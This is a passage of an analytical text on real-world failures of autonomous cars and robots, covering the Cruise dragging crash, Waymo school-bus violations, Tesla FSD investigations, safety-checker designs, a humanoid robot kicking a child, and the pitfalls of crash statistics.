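In the Cruise crash, the car applied a general safety rule in the wrong circumstances. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a road in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the lane of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 6 metres, dragging her underneath.

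The car had tracked her for more than half a minute. While she crossed its lane, it more than doubled its speed because a learned predictor forecast that she would be out of the way in time. The forecasts 4.8 seconds before impact were also consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but the system didn't account for possible collisions between two other road users, so the planner made no use of that information.

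After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car kept losing track of her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the car didn't send a braking command for another half second. Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that the car "unavoidably struck her", which is hard to reconcile with the braking analysis in the technical report, which Koopman cites.

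The car's behaviour after it stopped is more relevant to separability. The collision detector classed the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car's rule was to pull over to the edge of the road, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition", instead of making an emergency stop and staying put. The map also did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

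Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, because a stationary car in traffic may cause another crash. The planner and the motors carried out the rule correctly, but they were acting on a wrong description of the collision. The four-legged robot that Tsai and colleagues described failed in a similar way.

Remote staff couldn't prevent the dragging either. They connected within about five seconds and could see that the car had hit someone, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because it had just hit something and had lost track of a pedestrian nearby.

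That would be a better rule, and it would apply to any trip, and even to a delivery robot that lost sight of a child beside its wheels. So the crash shows that a general rule can be dangerous if it doesn't depend on the right facts, not that safety rules have to be learned separately for each task.

Two much cruder checks helped, and like the factory's laser scanner, neither had to recognise a human. The car braked before impact because it detected something in the road ahead, even though it no longer reliably classed the object as a person. Later, the woman's body made a wheel slip, and the car stopped because it could no longer move normally. It might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

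### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas and other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses too soon after stopping for them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two parts of the software.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a software version that used a different method to predict what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated one of its cars waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and sent the car past to clear the way.

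The feature was not new and had not caused this problem with the old predictions. A better forecaster can therefore make a car less safe if an older rule responds badly to its output. This is a real-world example of the difficulty with plug-in models of people, and testing the forecaster alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November, so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over waiting for it. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. But Education Week (2026) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 23 incidents by January 2026, some of them after the update.

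At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

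The car had stopped safely, but it passed the bus after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the assistant wasn't the only person who made this mistake. A human check can correct a car's mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones, especially if one wrong answer is enough to make a safely stopped car move. A more cautious design might let the assistant tell a car to stop but require stronger evidence before letting it pass a bus.

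NHTSA opened a new investigation in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the investigation covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations involving school buses since March 2026. Later changes may have worked, but the cars could also have committed violations that weren't cited.

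Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, a reduction of about 92%. If that is roughly right, the cars are much safer for pedestrians than ordinary traffic, despite these failures. But the figure compares Waymo's whole operation with human drivers, so it doesn't show which part of the system accounts for the difference.

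On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

### Tesla's supervised driving system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras. In its supervised form, a human driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible for the car. Tesla has described recent versions as end-to-end networks, but investigations of FSD show much less about how such networks fail than the Uber and Cruise investigations show about modular systems.

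NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The two most common kinds were driving through red lights and moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In some of the red-light cases, the car stopped completely before driving into the junction.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests a repeatable fault, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. But the filing doesn't establish whether the cars misread the light, recognised that it was red and went anyway, or responded to something else in the scene. Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests that the cars may have misread the light, but in an end-to-end system the signal on the screen may not be what determines how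 the car moves.

The other main investigation concerns a monitor that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can't see properly. Tesla developed the monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor gave no warning or gave one only just before impact, and FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

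Kim and colleagues' concern about shared mistakes applies here. Glare that blinds the cameras can keep the driving system from detecting the vehicle ahead, and a monitor that relies on the same images may not detect that anything is missing. A radar would have been a more independent check. By Tesla's own analysis, its updated monitor might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

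In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. A warning is of little use there because nobody inside can take over. NHTSA opened a review of how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). The following month, the agency began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

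### Companies that check a learned driver

Some companies now combine a learned driver with a separate checker. In January 2026, Nvidia described a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs an end-to-end network and a conventional modular system in parallel. A third component checks whether the network can handle the situation and switches to the conventional system when it can't. This resembles Raj and colleagues' hybrid planner, except that in Nvidia's system the network does most of the driving.

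Waymo uses learned components throughout its system, but it wrote in December 2025 that a validation layer in the car checks the paths its learned driver generates. In 2017, Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, published rules for such checks, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules set minimum distances based on speed, reaction time and braking, much like the factory separation formula. NHTSA's filings on Tesla don't describe a comparable checker in FSD, but they don't explain FSD's internal design, so it may have one.

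All this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their designs, which are not evidence that the checkers catch dangerous mistakes. A checker that measures distances also might not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing the school buses. The road beside a bus may be clear, but cars have to wait because a child might step into it. According to Waymo's recall report, the cars' ability to detect people and avoid collisions "remained fully functional" as they drove past. As far as the company knows, then, collision avoidance was working while the cars broke a rule meant to keep children's safety from depending on it.

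### A humanoid at a children's show

There is far less public evidence about accidents with household and entertainment robots. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a video in which the robot, a Unitree G1 in a clown wig, performs a spinning kick close to a group of children. The boy doubles over and falls. The organisers said that he wasn't seriously hurt and didn't need hospital treatment (Kowal, 2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*).

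Kowal writes that the robot was performing a programmed sequence of kung-fu moves and that the boy had apparently come within its reach. This is plausible, but neither article cites technical records. It is unconfirmed whether the robot was running a fixed routine or under remote control, and whether any system for detecting people was switched on. The subheading of Prada's article quotes unidentified engineers as saying the robot was working "as intended", but the article gives no source for the quotation.

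If the account of a fixed routine is correct, the robot was good at kicking but had no provision for spectators, much like the expert in Zhou and colleagues' tests that had no information about the person. The G1 weighs more than 30 kilograms, so its kick could do serious harm. Kowal also mentions a video from March in which a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face.

Preventing either incident would not have required a difficult judgement about the task. A barrier, or a scanner that stopped the show when anybody came within reach, would probably have prevented the kick. This supports having a separate safety layer for performances, where robots have no reason to come near the audience, but it doesn't show whether the same layer would work for a robot that has to come close to people, such as one that hands somebody a pair of scissors.

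### Why crash counts can't settle the question

Comparing crashes per mile isn't enough to tell whether modular or end-to-end cars are better designed, because pedestrians are much more common on some roads than on others. The following figures are invented to show how much this can matter.

| | Fleet A, mostly motorways | Fleet B, mostly city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 100 million miles | 20 million miles |
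| Pedestrians passed | 10 million | 100 million |
| Pedestrians hit | 10 | 20 |
| Hit per million miles | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hit per million pedestrians passed | 1 | 0.2 |

Per mile, fleet B looks ten times as dangerous as fleet A. Per pedestrian passed, it is five times as safe.

Miles driven are also a poor denominator for the school-bus incidents. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, which at two million miles a week is one citation for roughly every 1.2 million miles. That rate makes violations look rare because most of those miles had no stopped school bus. The useful figure is the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, which can't be calculated from mileage alone.

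Human supervision can hide failures too. Suppose a supervised car makes 100 dangerous mistakes and its driver corrects 95 of them, while a driverless car makes 10 over the same distance and nobody corrects any. If every uncorrected mistake causes a crash, the supervised car has five crashes and the driverless car has ten, although the driverless car's software made a tenth as many mistakes. Comparing FSD's crashes with Waymo's would have this problem. FSD also uses cameras alone, while Waymo uses several kinds of sensor, so even a large difference in crashes might have nothing to do with whether the software is modular.

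The counts may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) in June cites a Reuters investigation, accuses Tesla of using misleading statistics to promote FSD, and criticises gaps in the data that NHTSA collects. Better data would help, but very rare failures would still be hard to measure. Uber's test cars, for example, had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

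Some failures are also easier for investigators to explain than others, which biases the published evidence. Uber's records contained a label and a predicted path for each moment, so the NTSB could find when the system discarded the woman's past positions. A single network may have no such record. Published explanations include many failures at the connections between modules partly because modular systems have connections that investigators can inspect. An end-to-end network could lose track of a pedestrian for a similar reason without anyone being able to identify the cause.

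Replaying recorded events would give a fairer comparison. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash kept the road and the car's approach the same, varied the woman's movements slightly and switched on a different braking system. Investigators could test an end-to-end car similarly by replaying its approach to the junction in Joppa with the light changed to green, then with the light hidden, then with the other traffic removed. If the car drove on whatever colour the light was, the problem would probably be in how it detected the signal or how it had learned to respond, and further replays could help to distinguish the two. Regulators would need the manufacturer's recordings and a working copy of the software the car was using at the time.
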